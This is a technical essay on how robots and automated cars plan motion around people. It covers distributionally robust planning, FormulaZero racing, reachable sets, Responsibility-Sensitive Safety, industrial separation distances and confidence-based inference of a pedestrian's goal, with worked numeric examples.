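# Distributionally robust planning when the other agent is a human

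## Robust planning against an unknown rival, and what a person changes

Distributionally robust planning is a way for a robot to choose its motion when it does not know how another agent will behave. Here, a robot is any automated system that plans its own motion near people, such as a car, a drone, a mobile robot or an arm. The planner keeps a set of plausible forecasts of the other agent, scores every plan under the forecast that is worst for that plan, and carries out the plan with the best score. The mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimization, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 2020, researchers applied the idea to one-tenth-scale racing cars, each of which had to work out its rival's driving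 style during the race. No people took part in those races, and a person differs from a racing rival in ways that affect almost every step of the method.

### Three ways to plan for a pedestrian at the kerb

A car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. From past observation, the planner estimates that the pedestrian will wait with probability 0.9 and step out with probability 0.1. These probabilities form the nominal distribution, which is the planner's best single estimate of how likely each behaviour of the other agent is. If the car keeps its speed, the cost is 0 when the pedestrian waits and 1 when the pedestrian steps out. The car can also slow down, which takes a little longer, and we suppose this has a cost of 0.2 whatever the pedestrian does.

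Expected-cost planning weights each outcome by its nominal probability. Keeping speed has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so the car keeps its speed. This choice depends on the estimated probability of 0.1. If pedestrians at this crossing really step out a quarter of the time, the expected cost is 0.25 and keeping speed is the wrong choice, but the planner cannot detect the error from the calculation alone. Kuhn and colleagues add that optimization tends to make such errors worse. A planner that searches many plans for the lowest expected cost will often choose one that appears to have a low cost because the forecast is wrong in its favour. This is called the optimizer's curse.

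Worst-case planning ignores probabilities. The planner sets bounds on what the pedestrian might do and chooses a plan that is safe for every behaviour within them. Stepping out lies within the bounds, so keeping speed has a cost of 1 and the car slows down, as it would even if the nominal probability of stepping out were one in a million. The usual objection is that treating likely and unlikely behaviour alike makes the car crawl past every pavement with people on it.

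*Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Leurent, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) compares two planners for a simulated car that must join flowing traffic at a roundabout without knowing which exits the other drivers will take. The first planner used a single model of the traffic, drawn at random from the possible ones. Over 100 episodes, its average return was 8.85 and its worst was 2.09. The second planner maximized the worst return over all the possible routes, and it averaged 10.78 with a worst return of 8.99. Planning for the worst case does not seem to have lowered the average return here, but the comparison favors the second planner because the first relied on one guessed model, whereas an expected-cost planner would have averaged over all of them.

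Distributionally robust planning sits between the two. The planner keeps the nominal distribution but allows for error in it by using an ambiguity set, which is the set of probability distributions over the other agent's behaviour that it treats as possible. The radius sets how far distributions in the set may be from the nominal one. The planner then chooses the plan with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

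This requires a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. A common choice is the chi-squared divergence. If the nominal distribution gives behaviour i the probability pᵢ, and an alternative forecast gives it qᵢ, then

D(q, p) = Σ pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ)² − 1 = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

Let the alternative forecast put the probability of stepping out at 0.1 + δ, which leaves 0.9 − δ for waiting. The divergence is then δ²/0.1 + δ²/0.9, or δ²/0.09. The forecast belongs to the ambiguity set if this is no more than the radius ρ, so δ can be at most 0.3√ρ. Keeping speed does worst when δ is as large as the set allows, and the worst probability of stepping out is therefore

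0.1 + 0.3√ρ

At ρ = 0 the worst probability is the nominal 0.1, and the planner is an ordinary expected-cost planner. The worst probability rises to 0.25 at ρ = 0.25 and 0.4 at ρ = 1. Because the costs are 0 and 1, these probabilities are also the robust costs of keeping speed. Slowing down costs 0.2 under every forecast, so the planner switches to slowing down once ρ passes 1/9, or about 0.11. At ρ = 9 the worst probability reaches 1, and the planner becomes a worst-case planner.

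The two numbers in the formula are the expected cost of keeping speed, 0.1, and the standard deviation of that cost, 0.3. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) uses a bound of the same form, with the radius scaled differently. The worst expected cost over a divergence ball is at most the nominal mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. In effect, the method penalizes variation in a plan's cost. A larger radius barely raises the bound for a plan that costs much the same whatever the pedestrian does, but raises it a great deal for a plan that depends on the pedestrian waiting.

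When the nominal distribution comes from counting, the radius can be set from the sample size. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) sets it so that, for large samples, the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. With two behaviours and 95% confidence, the radius is about 3.84 divided by the number of pedestrians observed. A radius of 0.25 then corresponds to roughly 15 pedestrians and a radius of 1 to about four, though the approximation is poor for samples this small. The car in the example would slow down until it had data on about 35 pedestrians. This assumes that the person now at the kerb behaves like the people in the sample, which cannot be checked with the formula.

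The chi-squared divergence also excludes any behaviour that has zero probability in the nominal distribution, which matters when the other agent is a person. Suppose the nominal distribution gives zero probability to the pedestrian stepping out, dropping something and turning back. Any forecast that gives this behaviour a positive probability has infinite divergence, so it is left out of the ambiguity set, however large the radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, uses the word "pops" for a behaviour that has no nominal probability but gains some in the worst case. This cannot happen under the chi-squared divergence, but it can under other measures, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any one event. A radius of 0.15 in that measure also raises the worst-case probability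 of stepping out to 0.25, but the planner could equally place the extra 0.15 on a behaviour it has never recorded, provided someone has listed that behaviour as a possibility.

### How FormulaZero races an unknown rival

*FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) races two small cars against each other over two laps. The faster car wins, and a crash counts as a loss. Racing teams keep their strategies secret, so the planner cannot collect data on its opponent in advance. The researchers chose racing because a car can lose by being too cautious as well as too reckless, which makes it a fair test of whether a planner can be robust without being too cautious.

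Before any race, the researchers build a library of prototypes, which are behaviour models that the planner later tries to match to its opponent. Each prototype combines a neural network that proposes short-term goals with a set of weights on thirteen penalties, including those for sharp turns, hard acceleration, lack of progress, closeness to the other car and lagging behind it. The researchers create the prototypes through self-play, without recordings of human drivers. Each candidate races a copy of itself in simulation, and its score is the lap time of the car that started behind. A search procedure proposes new weights, always accepts a faster candidate and sometimes accepts a slower one. Five populations of 160 candidates run in parallel, ranging from one that accepts almost any candidate, and so explores widely, to one that strongly favours speed. The populations exchange members during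 the search. After 100 rounds, which took 20 hours on a server with 88 processor cores, the researchers draw a small subset from the fastest population, using a sampling method that makes near-duplicates unlikely. Ten prototypes served as opponents in the main simulated trials.

During the race, the planner represents its belief about its opponent as one weight per prototype. The weights add up to 1 and start out equal. This belief is the nominal distribution, and it serves the same purpose as the 0.9 and 0.1 in the kerb example.

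The planner then scores its options. In each planning cycle it samples a number of goals, computes a smooth path to each and discards any path that its predictions show ending in a collision. For every path p that remains, it computes a cost cᵢ(p) on the assumption that the opponent is prototype i. The robust cost is the highest expected cost over all reweightings q of the belief w that stay within the radius:

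robust cost of p = sup Σ qᵢ cᵢ(p), over all q with Σ wᵢ (qᵢ/wᵢ)² − 1 ≤ ρ

The planner first discards any path on which it predicts a collision, and the car follows the remaining path with the lowest robust cost. The planner therefore never uses the robust cost to weigh a crash against a fast lap, and relies instead on a yes-or-no check that is only as reliable as the prediction it uses.

The onboard computer has about 100 milliseconds per cycle, so the planner draws eight prototypes at random according to its belief, repeats allowed, and computes the robust cost over those eight draws. Sinha and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as the number of draws grows. With only eight draws, their bound is several times wider than the whole range of possible costs, so it offers no real assurance about any single plan. With eight equally weighted draws, a radius of 7 is also enough to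 put all the weight on a single one. At the highest setting in the experiments, a radius of 8, the planner therefore prepares for the worst of the prototypes it has drawn.

What remains is to learn who the opponent is. For this the planner uses a version of EXP3, an algorithm for the kind of problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines and sees only the payouts of the machines he plays. Each prototype is one machine. In every cycle the planner:

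- takes the eight prototypes it has drawn and computes how probable the opponent's recent movements would be under each of them
- converts each result into a loss, which is small if the prototype explains the movements well
- divides each loss by the prototype's current weight, so that prototypes it seldom draws are not favoured merely because they collect fewer losses
- shrinks the weight of each prototype exponentially in its estimated loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

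This step also has a guarantee that, over T cycles, the expected total loss exceeds that of the best fixed set of weights by at most an amount that grows with the square root of T. For ten prototypes and 150 cycles, the bound is about 38, or 0.25 per cycle, where the loss in one cycle is at most 1. Because those weights stay fixed for the entire race, they are a sensible benchmark when the opponent drives the same way throughout, but a much weaker one when the opponent changes their mind halfway.

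The radius stays constant during the race and only the centre of the ambiguity set moves, but the planner still becomes less cautious as it learns. In the kerb example, if further observation lowers the nominal probability of stepping out from 0.1 to 0.01, the worst-case probability at ρ = 1 drops from 0.4 to about 0.11. Similarly, a belief concentrated on one prototype has little spread, so the same radius adds little to the worst case. In later work, the data also change the shape of the set. The planner in *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) learns several modes of motion for a moving obstacle, gives each mode its own ambiguity set and combines these sets according to how likely each mode appears.

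### What the races showed

In simulation, Sinha and colleagues ran 400 races at each of six robustness settings, 40 against each of the ten opponents. They report each setting as the radius divided by the number of draws, which was eight. To measure danger, they recorded how often the time to collision fell below half a second, meaning the cars would touch within that time if both held their speed and direction. All the cars were physically identical and all opponents came from the fastest population, so a win rate clearly above 0.5 reflects a real advantage.

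| Robustness setting | Near-collisions, without adaptation | Win rate, without adaptation | Win rate, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.86% | 0.593 | 0.588 |
| 0.025 | 6.46% | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| 0.2 | 4.75% | 0.538 | 0.588 |
| 0.4 | 5.41% | 0.503 | 0.573 |
| 0.75 | 5.50% | 0.513 | 0.593 |
| 1.0 | 5.76% | 0.498 | 0.590 |

Robustness made the driving safer up to a point. Near-collisions fell from 7.86% at the lowest setting to 4.75% at a middle one, then were 5.76% at the highest. The margins of error are 0.65 to 0.90 percentage points, so the initial fall is fairly solid, but the later rise could be chance. The researchers fit a steadily declining curve to all six points, but the data support a more modest reading, that safety stopped measurably improving after the middle setting. One likely reason is that the highest settings barely differ, because at 0.75 the ambiguity set already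 contains nearly every weighting of the eight draws.

Without adaptation, this safety lowered the win rate from 0.593 to 0.498. At the highest setting, adaptation brought it back up to 0.590, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p = 0.00024). At the two lowest settings, adaptation made no significant difference, presumably because a planner with almost no margin for uncertainty has little caution to reduce.

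Sinha and colleagues conclude from these results that a robust planner that adapts can match the performance of a non-robust one without giving up safety. The evidence on safety is incomplete, because the near-collision rates come from races in which neither car adapted. The researchers attribute the recovered wins to the car becoming more aggressive as it adapts to its opponent, so some of the safety gained through robustness may have been lost. That may be acceptable in a race, but anyone who wanted to use the method near people would first need the near-collision rate for the adapting car, which the researchers don't report.

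Identifying the opponent took about 150 planning cycles in simulation, or 15 seconds. On the physical cars, which were tested with only one pairing of agents, it took roughly four times as many observations, which would be about a minute at the same rate. The researchers attribute the delay to errors in the cars' estimates of their own position and to glass and metal surfaces that disturbed the laser scanner. The physical test also left out a good part of the problem, because each car transmitted its position to the other over a wireless network and neither had to detect or track its opponent.

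Two more opponents, both programs written by people, came from outside the library. One predicted the other car's path and planned a route around it. The other switched between fixed lanes according to a learned rule, with a safety override that blocked any change likely to cause a crash. Each raced 180 times at the lowest and at the highest robustness setting, with and without adaptation. At the highest setting, adaptation raised the win rate from 0.483 to 0.717 against the route planner and from 0.572 to 0.739 against the lane switcher. At the lowest setting, the gains were smaller and not statistically significant.

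Surprisingly, these results are better than those against the library itself. The researchers suggest that an opponent who matches no prototype keeps the belief spread out, so the planner stays prepared for surprises. They present this as a hypothesis and call for tests with more opponents. It fits the method, since the radius has more effect when the belief is spread out. But two programs are a small sample, and they were unlike the library only in a limited sense, since both drove competently, tried to win and took care not to hit the other car.

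### What racing could take for granted

The method depended on several features of racing. The opponent's aim, to win the race, was known. The prototypes were good drivers because the search had selected them for short lap times. Against weaker opponents from a less selective population, the researchers' car won 85% of the races. The opponents did not learn or change strategy during a race. The planner had between 15 seconds and about a minute to identify its opponent, and it could lose the race if it guessed wrong during that time.

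Later racing research has mostly kept these conditions, and some of it relies on them more heavily. Zhu, Busch and colleagues (2022), in *A Gaussian Process Model for Opponent Prediction in Autonomous Racing*, assume that data from the opponent's earlier races are available and that the opponent follows a single, unchanging policy, or at most a known set of policies with labelled data for each. They train a statistical model on 5,000 data points to predict the opponent's next move and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. In simulation, their car won about as often as cars with other predictors and stayed safe in up to three times as many races.

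Imholz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *M-Predictive Spliner*, predict several opponents at once from their observed trajectories and report successful overtaking in up to 91.65% of attempts on a physical car. But when *End2Race* (2025) tested a related method, Predictive Spliner, the car only followed its opponent and never tried to pass, because it needed to follow for an entire lap to build a model. Training against opponents can replace some of this observation. Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found an overtaking rate of 87% for an agent trained against opponents, compared with 56% for one trained only to race. Each group chose its own opponents, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they show how much the field gains from opponents that it can record, follow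 for a lap or train against.

### Five differences when the other agent is a person

Sinha and colleagues name human-robot interaction as a subject for future work. A person breaks the assumptions of the racing work in five ways.

1. **Other aims.** The pedestrian at the kerb may want to cross, to wait for a friend or to let the car go first. A library selected for lap time contains none of these aims, and the chi-squared divergence cannot give weight to a behaviour that the library leaves out.

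2. **Errors.** People misjudge speeds, look at their phones and stumble. The search that bred the prototypes was designed to remove mistakes of this kind, so the planner would meet them for the first time on the road.

3. **Reactions to the robot.** A pedestrian who sees the car slow down may step out because it slowed, so the right forecast depends on the plan that the forecast is supposed to help choose. FormulaZero uses one ambiguity set for all its candidate plans, and *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025) could point to no earlier work on robust motion planning in which the set depends on the planner's own decision.

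4. **Little time to observe.** At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 200 metres in the 15 seconds that FormulaZero needed to identify its opponent in simulation. A pedestrian may be in view for a small part of that time, and the car will probably never meet the same person again.

5. **A body that can be hurt.** A crash cost the racing car one race out of 400, and a good average could absorb it. An injured pedestrian gets nothing back from the encounters that went well, so a planner's average result says little about whether it is safe to use near people.

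## Guarding against everything a person might do

Worst-case planning handles most of these differences by using only bounds on how fast the person can move, without forecasting what they will do. One pedestrian may step out to catch a bus, another may stumble off the kerb, and a third may step out because the car slowed down. The bounds cover all three from the moment they come into view, so the planner needs no prototype for any of them and no time to observe them.

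A bound on how pedestrians can move is also easier to check than a forecast of how they will move. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving and suggest that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that rate on the road, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. A forecast that fails very rarely could therefore pass every affordable test and still lead to a death. A bound can be checked against what people are physically able to do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the acceleration of the sprinter Usain Bolt, which few pedestrians will exceed.

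### Reachable sets and the safe speed at the kerb

A person's reachable set contains every position they could occupy at time t. If the planner has only the person's current position and top speed u, the set is a disc of radius u × t around that position, and it grows over time whatever the person intends.

Robots can use these sets in model predictive control (MPC), where the robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and replans from the new state. Robust MPC accepts a plan only if the robot stays clear of the person's reachable set at every moment and ends in a state it can safely hold, such as standing still. Without the second condition, a car could follow a safe three-second plan and then be going too fast to stop in the fourth second.

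Suppose that the pedestrian at the kerb is 2 m from the car's lane and may set off straight across at 2 m/s, which would bring them into the lane after 1 second. The car needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If we ignore the car's length, it passes first when it is at most v × 1 metres away as the pedestrian sets off, where v is its speed. It stops in time when it is at least 0.5v + v²/12 metres away. Between these two distances it can do neither, and this stretch disappears only if

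0.5v + v²/12 ≤ v, which gives v ≤ 2 × 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 6 m/s

This is about 22 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car could not avoid a pedestrian who set off when the car was about 14 to 23 metres away.

A child who runs at 4 m/s reaches the lane in 0.5 seconds, just as the car begins to brake. The same formula then gives v ≤ 0, so changing only the child's assumed top speed lowers the car's maximum safe speed from 22 km/h to zero. Many children can run at 4 m/s, so a planner that used this bound could not drive past a child standing 2 m from its lane.

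The calculation also counts every contact as a failure. With the child at the kerb and the car moving at 1 m/s, the stretch in which the car can neither pass nor stop is 8 cm long, and any collision would happen below walking pace. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) allows low-impact contact, since its robot arm helps people to dress, which is nearly impossible without touching them. The planner encloses the possible positions and velocities of the person's hand in ellipsoids and accepts a plan if the robot either avoids contact or keeps the potential impact force below a limit. That force depends on the masses of the robot and the hand and on the difference between their velocities. If the planner finds no acceptable plan, the robot stops.

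This definition of safety made the robot markedly more efficient in simulation and in a real dressing task. But Li and colleagues learn the ellipsoids from data, so their guarantee holds with high probability rather than for every possible movement. They also assume that a person in the same position relative to the robot always moves the same way, though a tired or startled person may not.

### Working backwards from a collision

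Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backwards from a collision. It computes the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which the person could cause a collision within a given time, even if the robot does its best to avoid one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as a game in which one player tries to keep the system out of the unsafe states and the other tries to drive it into them.

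Let h(x) be the margin between robot and person in state x, with a negative value if they have collided. The robot chooses an action a, the person makes a movement b, and f(x, a, b) is the state that follows. In discrete time, the safety value of a state is

V(x) = min { h(x), maxₐ min_b V(f(x, a, b)) }

A state is safe if V(x) is not negative. That requires a margin now and at least one robot action that leads to another safe state whatever the person does. At 50 km/h, the car is in an unsafe state anywhere between 14 and 23 metres from the pedestrian's path.

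The order of the two choices matters because the person moves after the robot has committed itself. Bansal and colleagues explain that this order does not mean the disturbance really responds to the robot. One of the movements within the bounds will be the worst for whatever the robot has just done, and the guarantee has to cover it. The method therefore also covers a pedestrian who does respond to the car, without modeling how pedestrians respond.

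The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation. The traditional method stores V on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six. Recent work often replaces the grid with a neural network. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), for example, describes how reinforcement learning can approximate the safety value in systems with many variables. Using a network makes larger problems manageable, but its errors can make an unsafe state look safe, and the mathematical guarantee does not cover such errors.

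A robot that always took the safest action would get little done. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) attributes this caution to the controller never letting V fall, even when the robot is far from danger. The usual remedy is a safety filter, which leaves the ordinary planner in control until the robot nears the boundary of the safe set.

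How the filter intervenes also matters. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), researchers tested two versions on a robot car that had to change places with a human-driven car, which swerved directly into its path. The first version switched to the action that best kept the cars apart, and the robot car swerved violently off the road. The second chose the safe control closest to the planned one, and the car completed the manoeuvre fairly smoothly. The researchers concede that absolute safety on a crowded road "may not be realistic". The journal version, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), leaves pedestrians, cyclists and robot arms near people to future work.

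Much of that work remains to be done. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses both abrupt and gradual filters, but on a robot hand that turns objects. The filter in *FAITH* (2026) switches to reducing harm when it can no longer prevent a violation. That would suit the child at the kerb, where no moving car can rule out a collision but a slow one would do less damage. Few tests of such filters involve pedestrians. Better filters would still depend on the bound, because the safe set is always relative to the disturbances the designer has assumed, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains.

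### From anything possible to anything reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company developing self-driving cars, reject planning for the worst case in traffic. A car surrounded by others cannot stop one of them from driving into it, and it could avoid being surrounded only by staying off the road. They propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that require a car to prepare for every reasonable behaviour of other road users. A car that follows these rules should never cause an accident.

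The basic rule fixes how far a car must stay behind the car in front:

d = v_r T + ½aT² + (v_r + aT)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and T is the rear car's response time, during which it may accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.

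Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with T = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car needs a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat the front car as a stationary obstacle and stay 47 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would not allow traffic to flow normally. Assuming that the front car will brake no harder than a reasonable 8 m/s² shortens the required gap by 25 metres.

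When the distance becomes too short, the rear car has until the end of the response time to start braking at b or harder, and it must keep doing so until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it will then never hit the front car, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. They extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules.

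For pedestrians, the distances can be very short. If someone standing in a residential street accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, they move 50 cm, so the car only has to be able to stay out of a circle of that radius. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but their formula gives about 5 metres with the same values. In both cases they assume that the pedestrian notices the danger and stops. The table applies four assumptions to a pedestrian 2 m from the lane, with the same car as before.

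| Assumed movement | Time to reach the lane | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at 4 m/s | 0.5 s | 0 |
| Walks at 2 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| Starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and keeps going | 1.4 s | 11 m/s (40 km/h) |
| Starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.5 s, then brakes (the RSS example) | Never | No limit |

The pedestrian starts the same way in the last two rows but looks up in only one of them. Because of this difference, the car may go at any speed in one row and at no more than 40 km/h in the other.

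RSS relaxes the worst case further where cars have priority. If a pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that they will stay on the pavement, so it can approach at normal speed. If they step out, the car must brake if it can still stop in time, and must swerve if it can do so without causing another accident. If it is too late for either, the car is not responsible for hitting them. A car may likewise assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out in front of it. But mistakes like these are a large part of the reason for planning against the worst case around people, and a child who makes one is just as badly hurt when the car has followed every rule. RSS's guarantee is about who causes an accident, which is weaker than a guarantee that nobody will be injured.

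Some researchers who use reachable sets have made the same concession. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), Matthias Althoff and colleagues compute the areas that other road users could reach but exclude behaviour for which the other party alone would be responsible.

### Keeping a robot arm at a distance

Factories can stay closer to the original idea. Under speed and separation monitoring, an industrial arm slows down or stops as a person approaches, so that it always comes to rest before they can touch. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the quantities involved: the person's speed towards the robot v_h, the system's reaction time T, the arm's deceleration b and an allowance C for errors in sensing. If the arm moves towards the person at speed v_r,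 the necessary separation is

S = v_h (T + v_r/b) + v_r T + v_r²/(2b) + C

The first term is the distance the person covers before the arm stops. The next two are the distances the arm covers while it reacts and while it brakes. Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², the allowance is 10 cm, and the person approaches at 2 m/s. The separation is then 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9 metres. For a person running at 4 m/s, it is 1.5 metres. Doubling the assumed speed brought the car at the kerb to a standstill, but here it requires another 60 cm of floor space, because the arm stops in a fraction of a second and can wait without holding up traffic.

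An industrial standard now requires rules of this kind. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the separation formulas into a mandatory annex. The companion standard for robot manufacturers excludes service robots that interact with the public, so the clearest worst-case rule applies in workplaces where employers can control who comes near the robot.

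In a typical installation, a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot arm. The arm runs at full speed when the outer zone is clear, adjusts its speed in proportion to the person's distance when someone is in the outer zone, and stops when someone enters the inner zone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system that records where operators stand and proposes new zones, which it compares with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. Past behaviour can reasonably guide a cell's layout, but the separation distance still has to protect an operator who does something new.

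Even in factories, engineers try to reduce this caution. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) criticizes standard monitoring for assuming that a person keeps moving at the same speed, which leads to unnecessary stops. Its controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm will come while the arm brakes. In simulation and on a real arm, the better of its two versions had 63% less average error in following the intended path than the other, though this figure doesn't measure the person's safety. Assuming constant speed is cautious only when the person is slowing down, and it underestimates the danger from someone who has just started to run.

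### When people exceed the bounds

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because a higher value for B covers more of what drivers do but makes the car more defensive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts. This weakens one of the main arguments for worst-case planning. Unlike a physical limit on how fast people can run, a limit on how hard drivers will reasonably brake is a claim about their behaviour. It works like a forecast that gives zero probability to everything beyond the limit, much as the chi-squared ambiguity set excludes any behaviour missing from the nominal distribution.

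If a driver exceeds an assumed bound, the cars can collide at considerable speed. In the example above, the rear car follows at 22 metres because it expects the front car to brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum that RSS requires, they collide at about 28 km/h. Even at 8.5 m/s², the impact speed is about 15 km/h. A more rigorous proof would not remove this risk. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to verify that cars which follow the longitudinal rules do not collide, but a theorem prover cannot establish that drivers will stay within the bounds.

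One response is to adjust the bounds while the robot watches the person. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) use a neural network to predict a driver's steering and acceleration. They track model confidence (β), which measures how well the network explains what the driver is doing. When the driver does something to which the network assigned a low probability, β falls and the planner guards against a wider range of movements. Recomputing the reachable set each time would take too long, so they train a second network in advance on a family of these sets, which lets the car check for a collision in about 4 milliseconds.

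They tested the method on two recorded traffic scenes where they expected the network to predict badly. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the far right lane as the automated car approaches at 21 m/s. With fixed confidence, the car detects the conflict 10.49 metres before the stop line, brakes as hard as it can and still crashes. With updated confidence, it detects the conflict at 52.46 metres and stops safely, braking at 4.2 m/s². In the other scene, a driver fails to yield at a stop sign, and updating the confidence increases the detection distance from 5.83 to 47.8 metres.

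These are large improvements, but the sets are far from covering everything the driver might do. At full confidence, Nakamura and Bansal keep only the central 7.5% of the predicted distribution for each control. At the lowest confidence, the range is almost six times as wide but still covers only about 41% of the original distribution. But the planner allows for the driver holding an extreme control throughout the three-second forecast, so the set of positions is wider than these percentages suggest. They also tuned the lowest confidence by hand on the same two scenes, and they leave for future work interaction in which both sides react.

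An adjustable bound also takes time to adjust. In the kerb example, every tenth of a second the planner takes to detect that its forecast was wrong lowers the safe speed by 1.2 m/s. The traffic recordings contain one position every half second. If the car needed one more observation at that rate before it reacted to the walking pedestrian, its safe speed would fall from 6 m/s to zero.

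## Inferring what the person wants, and how far to trust the inference

A forecast based only on a speed bound is the same for a pedestrian running to catch a bus and one waiting for a friend. Most people are on their way somewhere, and a robot that can work out where they are going can plan around a much narrower forecast. Someone who has taken three steps towards a doorway will probably keep going, so a robot that knows about the doorway can predict their path several seconds ahead.

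### Inferring a goal from a few steps

Robotics researchers often describe such a person with the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Let Q(x, u, g) be the value of action u to a person at position x whose goal is g. The probability that they take this action is

P(u | x, g, β) = exp(β Q(x, u, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′, g))

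where the sum covers every action u′ open to the person. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best action.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, apply the model to people walking across a room. They score each step by its length plus the distance that would remain to the goal, and a lower total means a higher value. The robot starts with a belief b(g) over a list of possible goals and updates it after each step with Bayes' rule:

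new b(g) ∝ P(u | x, g, β) × b(g)

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb is heading either for a bus stop 10 m away, straight across the road, or for a shop 10 m along the pavement. Both goals are equally likely at first, and each step is one metre in either direction. A first step towards the road leaves the person 1.05 m closer to the bus stop than a step along the pavement would. With β = 1, someone heading for the bus stop steps towards the road with probability 0.74, and someone heading for the shop does so with probability 0.26. The estimated probability that the person is heading for the bus stop rises to 0.74 after one step towards the road, 0.90 after two and 0.97 after three. With β = 3, it reaches 0.96 after the first step.

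FormulaZero updated a belief over prototypes in a similar way but needed about 150 planning cycles, probably because two goals in different directions are much easier to tell apart than ten fast driving styles. But at the kerb, even one step may be too long to wait. A pedestrian walking at 2 m/s takes half a second to complete a step, and a delay of that length was enough to reduce the car's safe speed to zero. The inference is more useful if the car can track the person as they walk up to the kerb.

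### Model confidence

The inference goes wrong if the person's real goal is not on the robot's list. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so the robot settles on whichever goal fits best and confidently predicts the wrong path. Fisac and colleagues propose using β to detect this. Researchers traditionally read β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as model confidence, meaning how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing at the moment. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill. The robot doesn't have to decide whether the person is being irrational or its model is missing something, because its forecast is unreliable in either case.

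The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after every movement with the same rule it uses for the goals. Between observations, it shifts this belief slightly towards equal weights, so older evidence counts for less.

To see one update, take two actions whose values differ by 1, and let β be either 0.1 or 3 with equal prior odds. The person takes the worse action. The probability of this was

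1 / (1 + e^0.1) = 0.475 if β = 0.1

1 / (1 + e^3) = 0.047 if β = 3

The belief in β = 0.1 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.047), or about 0.91. The forecast for the next action also spreads out, with the probability of the better action falling from 0.74 to 0.56. Confidence returns more slowly than it falls. If we ignore the fading of old evidence, the person has to take the better action four times in a row before the belief in β = 0.1 drops below 0.5.

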